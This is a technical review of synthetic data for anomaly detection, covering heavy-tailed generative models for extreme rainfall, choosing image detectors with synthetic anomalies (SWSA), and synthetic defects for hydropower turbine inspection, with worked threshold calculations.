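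Suppose a detector looks for faulty gauges in a rain-gauge network. Real storms are then normal data, and an alarm during a storm is a false alarm. The engineer generates 1,000 storms with probabilities between 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000, and another 1,000 that are rarer still. At the current threshold, the detector raises an alarm on none of the ordinary days, 10% of the first group and 60% of the second. The overall false alarm rate is:

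0.009 × 10% + 0.001 × 60% = 0.15%

That is one false alarm every 22 months. If this is too many, the engineer can raise the threshold and repeat the calculation. An ordinary generator with an accurate tail would need to produce about a million maps to include 1,000 of the rarest storms. However, any error in the labelled probabilities directly affects the result.

For a flood alarm, the same storms are instead the events to catch, and the engineer counts how many fail to trigger it. This is closer to the use Bhatia and colleagues suggest, which is to stress-test a city's flood defenses with the maps.

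Generating whole storms is useful because the same amount of rain can cause very different floods. Tsao and colleagues took 39 historical rainfall patterns over two Houston watersheds, scaled each to 429 mm in 24 hours, and ran them through a flood model. The middle 80% of peak flows ranged from 4,090 to 10,135 cubic meters per second. A standard design storm, with the rain spread evenly over the area, produced a peak of about 4,642. An alarm level based on that storm alone would not account for most of this variation.

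### Why an ordinary GAN's tail is too short

The ordinary GAN's trouble with rare storms has a mathematical explanation. Nearly all common neural networks are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their slope is bounded. For some constant L, moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d.

Suppose first that the latent variable is bounded, as uniform random numbers are, and always lies within a distance c of some point z₀. Every sample G(z) then lies within L × c of G(z₀), so the generator cannot produce anything further out, whatever data it trained on.

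*Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with data from a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails. The GAN roughly matched the two peaks, but all its samples lay between −15 and 15. For comparison, about 4% of values from a single standard Cauchy distribution lie outside that range. If real scores followed that distribution and generated scores stopped at ±15, a threshold meant to flag the most extreme 0.1% on either side would flag at least 4%.

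Using Gaussian latent variables, which have no upper limit, doesn't solve the problem. A sample can differ from G(0) by more than x only if the length of the latent variable exceeds x/L. For a Gaussian, this probability shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/(2L²)), so the generated tail is no heavier than that of a Gaussian with a larger spread. An exponential tail shrinks more slowly, and a Pareto tail more slowly still.

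Huster and colleagues give another proof for networks made of straight-line pieces, which include many common designs. With a single Gaussian input, the network has a finite number of pieces, so beyond the last bend it is a straight line. This line can stretch or shift the Gaussian tail but can't change its shape.

Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, extended the result to generators of bounded slope with any number of Gaussian inputs. They proved that if the samples have an extreme-value shape parameter at all, it is zero or negative. The proof uses the ratio between the average of the samples above a high level and the level itself. In a Pareto tail with shape 0.5, observations above any level t average 2t, so the ratio stays at 2. For a Gaussian, observations above 3 average 3.28 and those above 6 average 6.16, so the ratio falls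 towards 1. They showed that the ratio also tends to 1 for the generator's samples, which rules out a positive shape.

(They also quote a standard bound on the probability that a sample differs from its mean by more than ε, but their printed version, 2exp(−2ε²/L²), is too strong. For the simple generator G(z) = z and ε = 1, it gives 27%, while the real probability is 32%. The usual bound is 2exp(−ε²/(2L²)).)

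These theorems describe the far tail. A generator with a steep slope can approximate a heavy tail over a limited range, and that range might extend as far as an engineer needs. But the engineer can't confirm this without real observations from that range, which are not available.

The limit also partly applies to ExGAN. The rainfall totals requested from its generator come from a Pareto distribution, which can be heavy-tailed, but the generator's last layer restricts every pixel to values between −1 and 1. If 1 represents the wettest pixel on record, ExGAN can't produce a local cloudburst worse than any in the data, though a map's total can still exceed the record if heavy rain covers a larger area.

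### Heavy-tailed latent variables and new training losses

Huster and colleagues fix this by drawing the latent variable from a heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distribution. By the same straight-line argument, the generator's samples are then heavy-tailed too. If the measurements in a sample have different tails, raising each output to a suitable power adjusts the shape of its tail.

Training also needs a different loss. Common measures of the distance between real and generated data, such as the Wasserstein distance, can become infinite when the data have no finite average, as with the Cauchy distribution. Huster and colleagues avoid this by taking a root of the distance between two points, which reduces the effect of very large gaps.

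Tail error here is the area between the real and generated tails on a logarithmic plot. For the times between keystrokes, the error was 21.1 for the Pareto GAN, 59.5 for a GAN with Gaussian latent variables and 67.8 for one with uniform latent variables. In a test with 1,000 measurements per sample, the error was 28 for the full method and 132 for a Gaussian GAN. It rose to 197 with heavy-tailed latent variables and the ordinary loss, so changing the latent variables without also changing the loss made the tail less accurate.

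In the Pareto GAN, a separate statistical method estimates the tail's shape from the training data, and this estimate has the same kind of uncertainty as the γ in the rainfall example. The GAN itself combines tails of that shape with a realistic pattern in the rest of the data.

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Generative Learning with Lipschitz-Regularized α-Divergences Allows Minimal Assumptions on Target Distributions*, improved the loss without needing a tail estimate. Their measure compares the generated distribution P with the real one Q by way of an intermediate distribution η:

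D(P, Q) = smallest value over η of [ D_α(η, Q) + L × W(P, η) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, and D_α is a measure based on the ratio of two densities. The generated data only have to be close to η under W, and η only has to be close to the real data under D_α. They proved that the resulting loss is finite for any real distribution, provided the generated one has a finite average. This makes training more stable, but a generator with bounded slope and Gaussian latent variables still can't produce a heavy tail, whatever loss is used.

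### Diffusion models and rare weather

Diffusion models usually start from Gaussian noise, but they can start from heavy-tailed noise instead. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a heavy-tailed model covered a wider range of extreme values than a Gaussian model on US weather data.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) compared several models with controls whose neural networks always output zero. On artificial data with 150 measurements, one of the heavy-tailed models hardly differed from its control, so its tail came mainly from the noise rather than from learning. Both heavy-tailed models did learn a useful tail from wildfire sizes, where each observation is a single number. Cherkaoui and colleagues suggest that the difficulty in higher dimensions is at least partly due to a shortage of data. *E4GEN*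 (2026) found that, on time series, a heavy-tailed model produced a tail heavier than the real one and an ordinary model produced a lighter one.

In *Radial Tail Repair* (2026), the same three researchers correct an ordinary diffusion model after training. They treat each sample as a size and a direction, where the direction describes how the rain is divided among the cities, for example. They fit Pareto tails to the sizes of real and generated samples above a common level u, then stretch the large generated samples until the tails match. If the same share of each lies above u, a generated sample of size r becomes:

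new size = u × (r/u)^(γ_real / γ_generated)

With u = 100 mm, a real shape of 0.5 and a generated shape of 0.25, a sample of 150 mm becomes 225 mm. The method leaves samples below u and all directions unchanged. It can only stretch the tail, so it can't correct one that is already too heavy.

This method substantially improved the tails of ordinary diffusion models on hourly rainfall at 150 cities in each of two US regions, in tests that went as far as 1-in-1,000 events. It sometimes overcorrected on wildfire sizes because the real tail didn't quite follow a Pareto distribution. It also used 5,000 real samples to fit the tail, far more than many engineers have. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) also uses a generative model for the direction and an explicit formula for the size.

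A generator can sometimes estimate extremes better than a tail fit to the same short record. Liu et al. (2025), in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, trained a GAN on 36 years of temperatures from a climate simulation and compared it with 660 withheld years. The GAN's extremes stayed close to the withheld ones for return periods of several centuries, while an extreme-value fit to the 36 years was very uncertain. A simpler version of the GAN became increasingly biased at return periods beyond 120 years, so the design mattered, and few engineers have 660 years of data to compare designs. Temperature is also an easier case than rainfall because its tails are usually lighter.

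Tsao and colleagues built StormGen, a diffusion model that takes the first hours of a storm and generates the rest. To test whether it could go beyond its training data, they removed the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained it on what was left. They gave it the start of each withheld storm and had it generate extreme continuations. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real storm's duration and peak intensity.

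StormGen can therefore produce storms more severe than those it trained on, but it tends to make them too long and too wet. Given one hour of Harvey's rain, it produced a median forecast of 268 mm for the next 24 hours over the two Houston watersheds, compared with a reference value of 168 mm. One storm can't establish how often the model is wrong, but Tsao and colleagues found the same tendency elsewhere. They consider the storms suitable for stress tests, but say that the storms' frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities. An engineer who set a flood alarm at a percentile of the uncalibrated storms would probably set it too high.

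### Extreme events and failures

Bhatia's thesis *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2022), which includes ExGAN as an appendix, describes ExGAN's output as "extreme/anomalous data". Setting a threshold requires distinguishing extreme data from anomalous data. A record storm is a rare result of the same process that produces ordinary rain, so it belongs to the tail of the distribution of normal data, P⁺. A cracked bearing's vibration comes from a different process, P⁻, and no fit to the tail of the healthy bearing's data describes it.

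A failure does not always produce extreme readings. If a rain gauge jams and reports 0 mm during a storm, that reading is the most common value in the record. ExGAN would never generate this fault, because lowering τ only makes it generate more rain.

Extreme samples of normal data therefore help with the false alarm rate, and the bridge researchers used the highest scores of their generated vibration data for this purpose. They help with the miss rate only if the alarm should catch the extreme event, or if the event causes the failure in a known way. If a drain overflows when more than 90 mm of rain falls in a day, the tail of the rainfall distribution shows how often that will happen. But the engineer has to know the 90 mm limit from the drain's design, and the calculation leaves out overflows caused by a blocked pipe.

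Engelke and colleagues describe methods for separating normal extremes from abnormal ones by combining a score for an observation's size with one for its direction. If 20 neighboring gauges all report record rain, the size is unusual but the direction is familiar from earlier storms. The direction is also unusual when one gauge reports record rain and the other 19 are dry, which makes a fault more likely. These methods apply only to large observations, so the jammed gauge reporting 0 mm would need a separate check.

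A process can also change without anything breaking. Tsao and colleagues cite projections that the most extreme rainfall will intensify by about 7% for each degree Celsius of warming. In the rainfall example with γ = 0, increasing every amount by 7% would change 125 mm from the 100-year level to roughly the 44-year level. Generating more storms from the old record wouldn't reveal the change, because they would reproduce the old climate.

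## Choosing image detectors with synthetic anomalies: a test on 329 tasks

Before setting a threshold, an engineer has to pick a detector. Engineers usually run each candidate on a validation set of labelled normal and anomalous observations and keep the one with the highest AUROC. Without recorded failures, the anomalies in that set have to be synthetic. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, tested this approach on 329 image-detection tasks. Their method, SWSA (Selection With Synthetic Anomalies), often found the best detector for photographs of birds and flowers, but for factory products it did so about as often as a random guess would.

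### Making anomalies from ten normal images

SWSA needs as few as ten normal images and trains no generator. It turns some of these images into anomalies in one of two ways.

The simpler way is CutPaste, an existing technique that copies a random piece of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. A picture of a cable might then show a patch of insulation where there should be copper.

The other way uses a diffusion model to blend two normal images. The model converts each image to noise, and its innermost layer gives a compressed description of the content, h₁ for one image and h₂ for the other. The program mixes the two:

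h = 0.3 × h₁ + 0.7 × h₂

It then starts from the first image's noise and removes it step by step, using the mixed description. The result usually has realistic texture and background, but parts of the object are wrong. Pairing each of ten images with each of ten others gives 100 anomalies. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Fung and colleagues didn't adapt it to the products.

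Neither technique uses information about likely failures, so this test is stricter than the one by Das and colleagues, whose image generator worked from a list of expected defects.

### The tasks and the candidates

The tasks come from four image collections, which cover 200 species of bird, 102 species of flower, and 27 kinds of industrial product (15 from MVTec AD and 12 from VisA). Each species or product is the normal class in one task. When the black-footed albatross is normal, for example, the anomalies are photographs of the other 199 bird species. In the industrial tasks, the anomalies are photographs of real defects.

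All ten candidate detectors use the same scoring rule. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the anomaly score is the sum of the squared distances to the three most similar normal images. The candidates differ only in the network. Five use ResNets and five use vision transformers, both common designs for image recognition.

For each task, SWSA picks the candidate with the highest AUROC on the synthetic validation set. Fung and colleagues checked whether that candidate was also the best on real anomalies. They compared SWSA with two other strategies, always picking the largest network and picking with a validation set whose anomalies were unrelated TinyImageNet photographs, like those other researchers have used as training outliers. The table shows how often each strategy picked the best detector and, in brackets, the average AUROC of its picks on real anomalies.

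| How the detector was chosen | Birds (200 tasks) | Flowers (102) | MVTec AD (15) | VisA (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion anomalies | 109 (0.988) | 62 (0.994) | 2 (0.706) | 0 (0.764) |
| CutPaste anomalies | 62 (0.966) | 37 (0.974) | 2 (0.717) | 1 (0.772) |
| Unrelated photographs | 59 (0.982) | 57 (0.993) | 4 (0.733) | 1 (0.765) |
| Always the largest network | 32 (0.982) | 49 (0.994) | 4 (0.733) | 1 (0.765) |
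| Random guess (expected) | 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Best detector for every task | 200 (0.991) | 102 (0.997) | 15 (0.757) | 12 (0.824) |

Diffusion anomalies clearly helped in choosing detectors for bird images. On the 27 industrial tasks, using them led to the best detector twice, while random guessing would find it two or three times. Fung and colleagues write in a table caption that SWSA beats the baseline strategies in all settings, but in their MVTec AD results, always using the largest network did better on both measures. Their main text claims more narrowly that synthetic anomalies did best in six of eight settings, which is correct if ties count.

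That doesn't make choosing the largest network a good rule for factories. Doing so gave the best detector in 5 of 27 industrial tasks, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. There are too few industrial tasks to rank the strategies, but the results don't suggest that synthetic anomalies helped much.

The number of correct picks can also overstate how much the choice of detector matters. On flowers, selecting with diffusion anomalies found the best detector 13 more times than the largest-network rule did, yet the average AUROC was the same. The choice mattered most in a harder version of the bird tasks, which counts only the species hardest to tell from the normal one. The average AUROC was 0.653 for the largest network and 0.826 for the best possible choices. Selecting with diffusion anomalies reached 0.737 and with CutPaste 0.743, so each closed about half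 of the gap.

Fung and colleagues also compared complete rankings of the ten networks. The rank correlation was 0.866 for both birds and flowers, which means that diffusion anomalies put 42 of the 45 pairs of networks in the right order. Keeping only the five hardest synthetic anomalies per task put 41 pairs in the right order for birds and 43 for flowers. These rankings use each network's average over all the species, but an engineer usually has a single task, for which the 109 correct picks out of 200 are a better guide. On the industrial collections, the correlations weren't statistically significant.

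The pattern was similar in a test with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP can detect defects by checking whether a picture fits "a photo of a transistor" better than "a photo of a transistor with defect", and its accuracy depends on the wording. Testing ten wordings on diffusion anomalies identified the best one in 64 bird tasks and 38 flower tasks, but in only three of the 27 industrial tasks. Even for birds, choosing a wording this way was barely better than averaging all ten, with an AUROC of 0.973 compared with 0.972.

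### Why the products were harder

Unrelated photographs are too easy to detect. Most candidates had an AUROC of almost exactly 1 on them, so their scores were too close to rank them well. On both industrial collections, choosing with unrelated photographs gave exactly the same results as always using the largest network, probably because that network had a perfect score in every task and was chosen when candidates tied.

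Lau and colleagues also couldn't use their validation scores to decide when to stop training, because the scores with synthetic anomalies were nearly perfect. They used the validation loss instead, which keeps changing even once all the examples are on the correct side of the boundary.

Industrial defects have the opposite problem. Fung and colleagues plotted the features of normal images, real anomalies and synthetic anomalies for one task from each collection. Other species of bird and flower lay some distance from the normal images, as did the diffusion anomalies. The real product defects overlapped with the normal images, because a defect such as a bent pin changes very little of the picture. A detector that flags malformed objects may miss a bent pin, so success on diffusion anomalies is little help in choosing a detector for product defects.

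CutPaste anomalies lay closer to the real defects in these two-dimensional plots, but using them to choose a detector yielded the best one in only three of the 27 tasks.

The candidate detectors may partly explain these results. They describe a whole image with one list of features, in which a small defect can get lost, and even choosing the best candidate for each MVTec AD product gave an average of only 0.757. PatchCore, which compares images patch by patch, has reached 0.991 on the same collection. The test therefore leaves open whether synthetic anomalies could rank the detectors a factory would consider. In *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity* (2026), Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues, who monitor hydropower turbines, note SWSA's low accuracy on industrial images and find that faint synthetic defects rank detectors best.

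### Ranking detectors and setting thresholds

Suppose normal images have scores that follow N(0,1) on two detectors, A and B. Real defects score N(3,1) on A and N(2,1) on B, so A is better. The engineer has only synthetic defects, which are too obvious and score two points higher than real ones on both detectors. For each detector, the engineer sets the threshold that catches 95% of the synthetic defects.

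| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of synthetic defects | N(5,1) | N(4,1) |
| Scores of real defects | N(3,1) | N(2,1) |
| AUROC on synthetic defects | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| AUROC on real defects | 0.983 | 0.921 |
| Threshold | 3.36 | 2.36 |
| Expected miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Real miss rate | 64% | 64% |

The engineer correctly prefers A, because the two-point shift is the same for both detectors and leaves their order unchanged. But with these thresholds, either detector would miss 64% of real defects instead of 5%. Choosing a detector only requires knowing which one better separates defects from normal images, while setting a threshold requires knowing where the defects' scores lie.

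A shift in the scores of normal images can have a similar effect, and this may happen in SWSA. As Fung and colleagues describe the procedure, the normal validation images are among the images that each detector stores for comparison. If so, they score at least a third lower than new images would, for the same reason that PatchCore scores its own training images too low. This would raise every candidate's AUROC and might not change their ranking, but a threshold set on those scores would be much too low.

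The ranking fails if the shift differs between detectors. Suppose detector A is better than detector B at spotting the slightly unnatural texture that an image generator leaves. The synthetic defects might still score N(5,1) on A and N(4,1) on B, while real defects, which have no such texture, score N(2,1) on A and N(3,1) on B. The engineer would again choose A, even though B is better at detecting real defects.

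Even with a common shift, obvious anomalies make the ranking less reliable. 100 normal images and 100 synthetic defects form 10,000 pairs. In the table's example, detector A should put about 2 of these pairs in the wrong order and detector B about 23. If the synthetic defects scored five points higher, neither detector would be likely to make a single mistake, and the engineer would have to choose between them at random. If the defects' scores instead followed N(2,1) for A and N(1,1) for B, A would get about 790 pairs wrong and B about 2,400, a much clearer difference.

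Ranking detectors is easier than setting thresholds when both use the same synthetic anomalies, but the quality of the anomalies can matter more than the difficulty of the task. Das and colleagues used synthetic defects to set usable thresholds on industrial images, whereas SWSA's synthetic anomalies didn't reliably rank detectors on such images. The detectors and images differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Das and colleagues' list of expected defects may explain part of the difference.

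### Synthetic validation sets for sensors

Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) also ranked detectors for sensor data this way in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*. They injected nine kinds of artificial anomaly into more than 275 recordings and ranked over 5,000 trained models. They then combined these rankings with measures of how accurately each model predicts the data and how closely it agrees with other models. Choosing a model by the combined ranking worked as well as choosing one with a partly labelled dataset. They treated the threshold as a separate problem and didn't assume that scores from different detectors are comparable.

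Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection of Electric Vehicle Interior Sounds*, also leave out the threshold. They tested 28 autoencoders of different sizes for detecting faults in the sound inside an electric car. To make anomalies, they altered spectrograms (charts of a sound's frequencies) of healthy cars, for instance by adding a tone whose pitch rises with the motor's speed. Using these anomalies, they chose the same autoencoder as they would have using the test faults, and it had an AUROC of 0.88 across five kinds of fault. The 28 autoencoders averaged 0.74. Choosing the one that reconstructed healthy sounds most accurately, a common rule when no faults are available, gave 0.53, barely better than guessing.

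The test faults were also synthetic, although Kunte and colleagues based them on recordings of a real car and had experts judge them. More importantly, even the best autoencoder was bad at detecting modulation faults, with an AUROC of 0.60. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would miss about 90% of those faults. The engineer would have chosen the best available detector without learning that it could barely detect them.

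*RAMSeS* (Abdelmaksoud, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a GAN to make the validation anomalies. It trains the GAN on clean sensor data, generates many readings, and keeps those whose discriminator output is closest to the cutoff between normal and anomalous. It labels each reading "normal" or "anomalous" according to its side of the cutoff, inserts the readings into the recording, and ranks the detectors by how well they reproduce the labels.

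This makes the validation set difficult, which should help to separate the candidates. But the labels come from the discriminator where it is least certain, so a detector's correct answer can count as an error. In a well-trained GAN, where the discriminator's output is close to one half everywhere, the labels would be close to random.

*RAMSeS* therefore combines the GAN test with others, and Abdelmaksoud and colleagues report that the full system beats earlier selection methods on F1. Their water pump example shows how the GAN test can favor a poor detector. Using near-normal readings, the GAN test and a test with small amounts of noise both chose a detector that looks for readings in sparsely populated regions, and it became the combined choice of the robustness tests. When the pump failed, the flow dropped by 90%, from 32 liters a minute to 3.2. The chosen detector reached an F1 score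 of only 0.52, which Abdelmaksoud and colleagues count as a failure to detect the fault, while a combination of four detectors reached 0.87.

Synthetic validation is easier to justify when people know what the anomaly looks like. *Synthetic Data as Validation* (2023) describes adding artificial tumors to healthy CT scans and using those scans to choose which saved version of a tumor detector to keep. The versions chosen this way tended to work better on unfamiliar data than those chosen with a small set of real tumors. Kong and Ramanan had found a GAN's own samples useless for the same kind of choice, but those samples imitated normal data rather than a well-documented disease.

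Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, judges detectors without synthetic anomalies, by their agreement with a carefully chosen group of other detectors. This avoids guessing what failures look like, but a detector may be marked down for catching a failure that most of the group misses.

### How different can the synthetic anomalies be?

Shoshan and colleagues (2023) studied when a ranking on synthetic data must also hold on real data. They worked on ordinary image classification, where labelled examples exist but are scarce. They trained a GAN on the real images and used its samples as the validation set, so every real image could be used for training. They also adjusted the error rates measured on synthetic images to be closer to those on real images, which made model selection more accurate.

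Their guarantee uses the total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose images fall into groups. For each group, take the difference between its share of the real data and its share of the synthetic data, ignoring the sign, and add up the differences:

S = Σ | real share − synthetic share |

The total variation distance is half of S. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The gap between two classifiers' error rates can change by at most S from synthetic to real data. If one classifier's error rate is lower than another's by more than S on synthetic data, it must also be lower on real data.

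For example, suppose two inspection systems face these images:

| Type of image | Share of real data | Share of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 50% | 50% |
| Scratched | 30% | 10% |
| Dented | 20% | 40% |

Here S is 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. One detector catches every dent but no scratches, the other catches every scratch but no dents, and neither raises false alarms. On synthetic data, the dent detector misclassifies 10% of images and the scratch detector 40%, so the dent detector leads by 30 percentage points. On real data, it misclassifies 30% and the scratch detector 20%, so it trails by 10 points. The gap has changed by 40 points, the maximum possible when S is 0.4, so a lead of more than 40 points on synthetic data would have held on real data.

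Fung and colleagues estimated S for one task from each of their four collections by clustering images with similar features. The lowest value was 0.53, for CutPaste anomalies on an MVTec AD product. For the guarantee to apply there, one detector's error rate would have to be 53 percentage points below another's, and serious candidates rarely differ by that much. For birds, S was 1.04 with CutPaste and 1.26 with diffusion anomalies. The guarantee could never apply in those cases, because error rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Fung and colleagues conclude that they can't guarantee that SWSA preserves the ranking.

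The values of S didn't predict where SWSA would work, either. S was highest for diffusion anomalies on a bird task, yet SWSA picked the best detector for more than half of the birds with these anomalies. It was lowest for CutPaste on an MVTec AD product, where SWSA picked the best detector in 2 of 15 tasks with CutPaste. On a flower task, S was nearly the same for both kinds of anomaly (0.698 for diffusion and 0.697 for CutPaste), but SWSA picked the best detector for 62 flowers with diffusion anomalies and 37 with CutPaste. One task per collection is weak evidence, but the result isn't surprising, because S covers the worst case, in which the detectors' strengths and weaknesses line up exactly with the differences between real and synthetic data, as they do for the scratches and dents.

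Shoshan and colleagues also had an easier problem. Their GAN could learn from real examples of every class, so its samples could come close to the real distribution and make S small. In anomaly detection without failure data, the GAN has no real anomalies to learn from.

In the worst case, synthetic anomalies are no more reliable for ranking detectors than for setting a threshold. At a fixed threshold, a detector's miss rates on real and synthetic anomalies can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two anomaly distributions, but the gap between two detectors' miss rates can change by up to twice that distance. Ranking is easier in practice only because unrealistic anomalies often shift different detectors' scores in similar ways, and an engineer without real failures can't check whether this has happened.

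## Hydropower turbines: synthetic defects graded by severity

In a Pelton turbine, jets of water turn a wheel by striking metal buckets around its rim. Sand in the water wears the buckets down, stones dent them, and cavitation pits them as vapor bubbles collapse against the metal. Pröll and colleagues are developing a camera system to spot this damage. They had 190 images of one turbine, none showing defects, and no images of damage that matched their camera setup. Damaging buckets on purpose would have been too expensive, and the damage probably wouldn't have looked realistic.

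They instead edited synthetic defects into real images at four levels of severity and used the edited images to compare detectors. Before applying the method to the turbine, they tested it on the product images of MVTec AD, which include real defects, so that they could check whether the detectors they chose with it were good.

### From published descriptions to edited images

A language model first receives the name of the object and up to ten flawless images. It searches online for ways the object can fail and selects three to five that are common and visually distinct. For each one, it uses at least two independent sources to describe what the damage looks like and where it usually occurs.

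The literature rarely describes early damage, so these descriptions cover only the two most severe levels. The language model writes descriptions for the two milder levels by toning down the severe ones. This is a weakness because the mildest defects, which turned out to be the most useful for choosing a detector, have the least support in the literature.

The language model then writes instructions for FLUX.2, an image-editing model. FLUX.2 changes pixels all over a picture, even if the instruction asks for one small crack, and a detector might respond to those changes instead of the crack. The program therefore restores the original image wherever the edit made no meaningful difference:

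1. It matches the overall color of the edited image to the original.
2. It compares the two images patch by patch, using features from a pretrained network. A patch counts as changed if its difference is more than four standard deviations above the average difference in the background.
3. It pastes only the changed regions into the original, with softened edges, and adds noise to match the camera's grain.

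Finally, a scoring model rates how well each image fits its instruction, and the program discards poor edits. On MVTec AD it discarded 10% to 20% of the edits. This filter can't detect a mistake in the instruction itself, so if the description of mild cavitation is wrong, an image that matches it will still pass.

### Choice regret on product images

Pröll and colleagues used choice regret to measure how well synthetic defects work for selecting a detector. Choice regret is the best available detector's AUROC on real defects minus that of the selected detector. If the best available detector for cables has an AUROC of 0.97 and the selected one has 0.95, the regret is 0.02.

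The candidates were all versions of PatchCore, with different pretrained networks, image resolutions and other settings. Each trained on between one and eight flawless images. For comparison, Pröll and colleagues used real defects to find the single configuration that worked best across all 15 product categories. An engineer without real defects could not count on doing as well.

| How the detector was chosen | Average regret | Regret in the worst category |
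|---|---|---|
| Best single configuration for all products | 0.029 | 0.105 |
| Mildest synthetic defects (level 1) | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| Level 2 | 0.025 | 0.084 |
| Level 3 | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| Most severe (level 4) | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| All four levels together | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Choosing with the mildest defects cut the average regret by 45%, but the absolute gain was small. The average AUROC rose from 0.934 to 0.948, while the best possible choices would have given 0.964. Most of the gain came from a few products. In a smaller test with fewer configurations, the regret fell from 0.078 to 0.001 for hazelnuts and from 0.084 to 0.013 for transistors, while leather, tiles, carpet and bottles had almost no room for improvement.

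Pröll and colleagues conclude that defects near the limit of detection carry most of the useful information. The table only partly supports this, since level 2 did no better than level 4. The more practical result may be that all four levels together did almost as well as the mildest alone. When each level has the same number of images, the overall AUROC is the average of the four separate AUROCs. If two detectors score 0.90 and 0.94 on the mildest defects and both score 1.00 on the other levels, their overall AUROCs are 0.975 and 0.985, so the gap is smaller but the order is the same. An engineer can therefore include every level without knowing in advance which one works best.

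More realistic defects also led to lower regret. In the smaller test, the best single configuration had an average regret of 0.038. Choosing with defects from DRAEM, an older method that fills random shapes with unrelated textures, reduced this to 0.027. The new method reduced it to 0.010, and MIRAGE, another method based on image editing, reduced it to 0.011. On pills, however, DRAEM's defects led to a regret of 0.081, about twice that of the single configuration, so using crude defects can be worse than using none.

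These results are much better than those of Fung and colleagues, whose synthetic anomalies hardly helped to choose detectors for industrial products. But PatchCore detects small defects more easily than the detectors in that test, so the difference may not be due to the synthetic defects alone.

The method did not help choose detectors that show where a defect is. The chosen detectors averaged 0.866 on a measure of how well the marked regions overlap with real defects, slightly below the single configuration's 0.877 and well below the best possible 0.935. Pröll and colleagues think this is because the edited regions are larger and more continuous than real defects.

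### Results on the turbine

For the turbine, Pröll and colleagues made 20 synthetic images of each of four kinds of damage at each severity level, 320 in total. They trained four PatchCore detectors, each with a different pretrained network, on 30 of the real images. The table shows the AUROC on synthetic defects, averaged over the four detectors.

| Damage | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All levels |
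|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrasive erosion | 0.981 | 0.969 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Cavitation | 0.867 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| Fatigue cracks | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Stone impact | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| All damage | 0.948 | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |

The detectors found nearly all the severe damage but had trouble with mild cavitation. The severity levels are only descriptions in an instruction and don't correspond to a depth of pitting or a length of crack. For erosion, level 1 was even slightly easier to detect than level 2. These results therefore don't show how deep a pit has to be to be detected on camera, which the turbine's owner would probably want to know.

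A high AUROC could also mean that the detectors respond to traces of editing. To check, Pröll and colleagues made 320 edited images without defects and compared their scores with those of real images. The AUROC was 0.583, where 0.5 would mean the detectors couldn't distinguish the two. They also included the edited images among the normal data when they measured how well the detectors found defects. This is a good precaution because a detector that responded only to editing would get an AUROC far below 0.980, for instance about 0.67 with 320 edited and 160 real normal images.

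The check works only if the defect-free edits contain as many traces of editing as the defects do. The program restores every region that hasn't changed much, so an edit that adds no defect might leave very little edited material in the image. Pröll and colleagues don't say how much edited material remained in each defect-free image. A fairer control would use undamaged metal to repaint a region the size of a typical defect.

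Even an AUROC of 0.583 can affect where a threshold is set. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the edited images score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. A threshold that flags 1% of real normal images would then flag about 2% of the edited ones, so using the edited images to set a false alarm rate would put the threshold somewhat too high.

Pröll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the detectors would find real damage. They could not calculate the choice regret for the turbine because that requires real defects. They suggest using the system under supervision at first.

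Synthetic defects that work well on MVTec AD can work less well on other objects. Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, trained a classifier on flawless images and synthetic defects made from random noise patterns. On the textured materials in MVTec AD, it detected real defects with an AUROC of 0.995, matching a classifier trained on a tenth of the real defects. On reusable shipping containers, the same approach reached 0.70, compared with 0.88 for a tenth of the real defects. Like turbine buckets, these containers show wear even when nothing is wrong with them.

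Wahyudi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how defects change an image's features. They measured the angle between the average changes caused by synthetic and real defects, where 0° means the same kind of change and 90° means an unrelated one. The angle was 42° for the textures and 73° for the containers. The turbine images may well work better, because Pröll and colleagues made less crude defects and used them to choose a detector instead of to train a classifier. But nobody can yet measure the angle for the turbine, because that requires real defects.

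### The missing threshold

Pröll and colleagues write that a detector needs a threshold before anyone can use it in production, but they don't set or test one. The AUROC gives little idea of how well one would work. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.867 means that a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would miss about 77% of mild cavitation, and one with a 5% rate would still miss 53%. Real normal images could be used to set the false alarm rate, but with 160 left after training, the lowest rate a threshold can guarantee is 1/161, or 0.62%.

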